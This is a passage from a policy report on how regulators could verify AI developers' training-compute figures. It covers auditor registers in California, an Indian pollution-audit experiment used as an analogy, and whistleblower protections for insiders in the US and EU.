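The disclosure statement that large developers must file covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts. The act doesn't list compute among the contents, so the penalty of $1,000 for each day a company fails to correct false information wouldn't normally apply to a false compute figure. The state will publish a list of the companies that have filed. Researchers could compare that list with their own estimates and ask why a company is missing.

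### California's register of auditors

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) describes a bill that would require AI auditors to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency and meet minimum standards. An earlier version required the agency to set up online enrolment by 1 January 2027, according to BillTrack50's *CA AB1405*, but later versions may differ.

The register doesn't require anyone to have an audit. In the version described by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1405*, the rules apply to audits that another state law requires. California had no such law as of July 2026, according to the committee's *SB 813* (2026). SB 53 doesn't require audits, so the register would not lead anyone to check whether a model had passed 10²⁶ FLOP. AB 1405 also defines an auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third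 party, so the client apparently chooses and pays the auditor.

The second bill, SB 813, would set up a commission to write auditing standards, and would take effect only if AB 1405 became law. SB 813 defines an audit to include checking whether a model complies with state law. The commission could therefore write a standard for counting compute under SB 53, though the June 2026 version of the bill doesn't require one.

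The committee's analysis also describes Anthropic's proposal for independent evaluators to review developers' risk reports. The evaluators could publish their criticisms but not confidential details such as a model's "architecture, cost, or size". In an essay published alongside the proposal, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed compulsory outside testing for models above a compute threshold. If both proposals were adopted, the public would have to take someone else's word that a model was below the threshold, because an evaluator who knew its size or cost could not publish that information.

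### An experiment with pollution auditors

An auditor whose client can replace it has a reason to be lenient, even if its fee doesn't depend on the result. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years. Losing the client over an honest but unwelcome report would cost it $2.5 million. If a lenient report has a 5 per cent chance of causing a scandal that would cost the auditor $20 million, its expected loss from being lenient is only $1 million.

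Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied this problem in an experiment published in 2013. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many factories had to have their pollution audited by private firms that the factories chose and paid. The researchers worked with the state's environmental regulator for two years and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group kept the old system. For the other, the researchers randomly assigned auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent independent staff to repeat some of the measurements (back-checking). In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

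Under the old system, auditors reported a suspicious number of readings just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, while independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Under the new system, auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories also reduced their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

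The researchers made these changes together, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the payment method. But some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and were more honest under the new one. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution properly, and did so when it was in their financial interest.

Illinois's system looks a lot like the old one in Gujarat. The company chooses and pays the auditor, the two expect to work together again, and the results go to a regulator that rarely takes measurements itself. A compute threshold also gives companies the same reason to prefer a figure just below the limit. Illinois could fairly easily pay the auditors itself. The act already charges large developers a share of the cost of running the scheme, and the state could add the auditors' fees to that charge.

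Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and an established auditing industry, whereas few firms can audit a frontier developer, and some of them may already work for its competitors. If only four firms qualify and two have conflicts of interest, the developer has an even chance of guessing which one it will get. Developers would also object to an auditor they didn't choose reading their most valuable secrets.

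Back-checking is even harder for training runs, because a run is over by the time anyone audits it, whereas a second inspector can remeasure a factory's chimney a few days later. Unless the cloud provider kept its own logs, a second auditor would mostly reread the same ones, which the developer controls. Back-checks would therefore catch an auditor that ignored the logs, but they wouldn't detect falsified logs.

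The effect on pollution is the least likely to carry over to compute audits. Factories cleaned up because an honest report could lead the regulator to punish them. A developer that expected an honest compute audit would probably notify the regulator rather than train a smaller model. The public would then benefit only if the safety duties that followed notification did some good.

### What insiders can add

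Auditors and officials mainly see what a company has written down, but an employee may know the reasons behind it. Suppose the company with the 60-day run assumed 35 per cent utilisation and achieved 46. Auditors could see from the logs that the assumption was too low, but an engineer who heard a manager say "put 35, or we'll have to notify" could testify that the company set it too low deliberately. Employees can also describe plans that managers have agreed on but not recorded.

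Whether they come forward depends partly on the risk to their careers. California's SB 53 and the EU approach this differently:

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use it | Employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents | People with a professional connection to a provider, including contractors |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Suspected violations of the AI Act |
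| Who receives it | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or managers and colleagues with authority to act | The AI Office |
| Anonymity | Through an internal channel that large developers must provide | Through a secure inbox |
| Protection from retaliation | Employees can sue | Depends on the law that governs their contract |

Wilson Sonsini notes that employees who sue under SB 53 can ask for a court order and their legal costs. Illinois has similar protections and also lets covered employees report to its emergency management agency. New York's act has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine.

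SB 53's special protections don't cover most of the people who know how much compute a model took. An engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster, for example, isn't covered because the job doesn't include dealing with safety incidents. But Kodama and Chen point out that California's general labour law protects any employee in the state who has reasonable cause to believe that an employer has broken a state or federal law and reports it to the government. If the company released a model of 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP without the required transparency report, that law would protect the engineer for reporting it.

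Reporting a plan is riskier. SB 53 doesn't require a company to disclose its plans, so if the engineer learns that managers privately intend to double the size of the next training run, the company hasn't broken SB 53 and the general labour law doesn't apply. Even a safety employee would be protected only with reasonable cause to believe that the plan posed a specific danger of catastrophe. The law therefore gives the least protection to people who report plans, which are the hardest for a regulator to discover by other means.

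The EU tool is open to many more people. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* explains that people who use it can write in any official EU language, follow the progress of their report and answer officials' questions without giving their names. The AI Office has two other channels, but neither is anonymous. One is for complaints about AI systems and doesn't cover the duties of model providers. The other is for companies that build products on someone else's model, and these companies are unlikely to know how much compute was used to train it.

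The right to send a report is separate from protection against being sacked for it. Since August 2026, according to Kodama and Chen, the EU's Whistleblowing Directive has protected employees whose contracts fall under EU law. If an American developer failed to notify the Commission of a model trained with 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, an engineer in its Dublin office could report this with legal protection. A colleague in San Francisco could use the same inbox but might have no protection in the EU or the US, because the AI Act isn't a US state or federal law. Companies that signed the code of practice have promised not to retaliate against people who give the authorities information about systemic risks, but a company could argue that a compute figure isn't information about a risk.

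An insider can also be wrong. The engineer may have seen a large job on the cluster without knowing that it was a failed experiment, which the EU doesn't count. The Commission should therefore use a tip mainly to decide what to ask for. If it asks for "documents about training compute", the company can choose what to send. If it asks for the minutes of a meeting on 12 March, the company can't easily answer without sending them, and withholding them would itself be grounds for a fine. But a more precise request also reveals more about who gave the tip. Only a few dozen employees have read the imaginary developer's plan, and far fewer would have been at the meeting.
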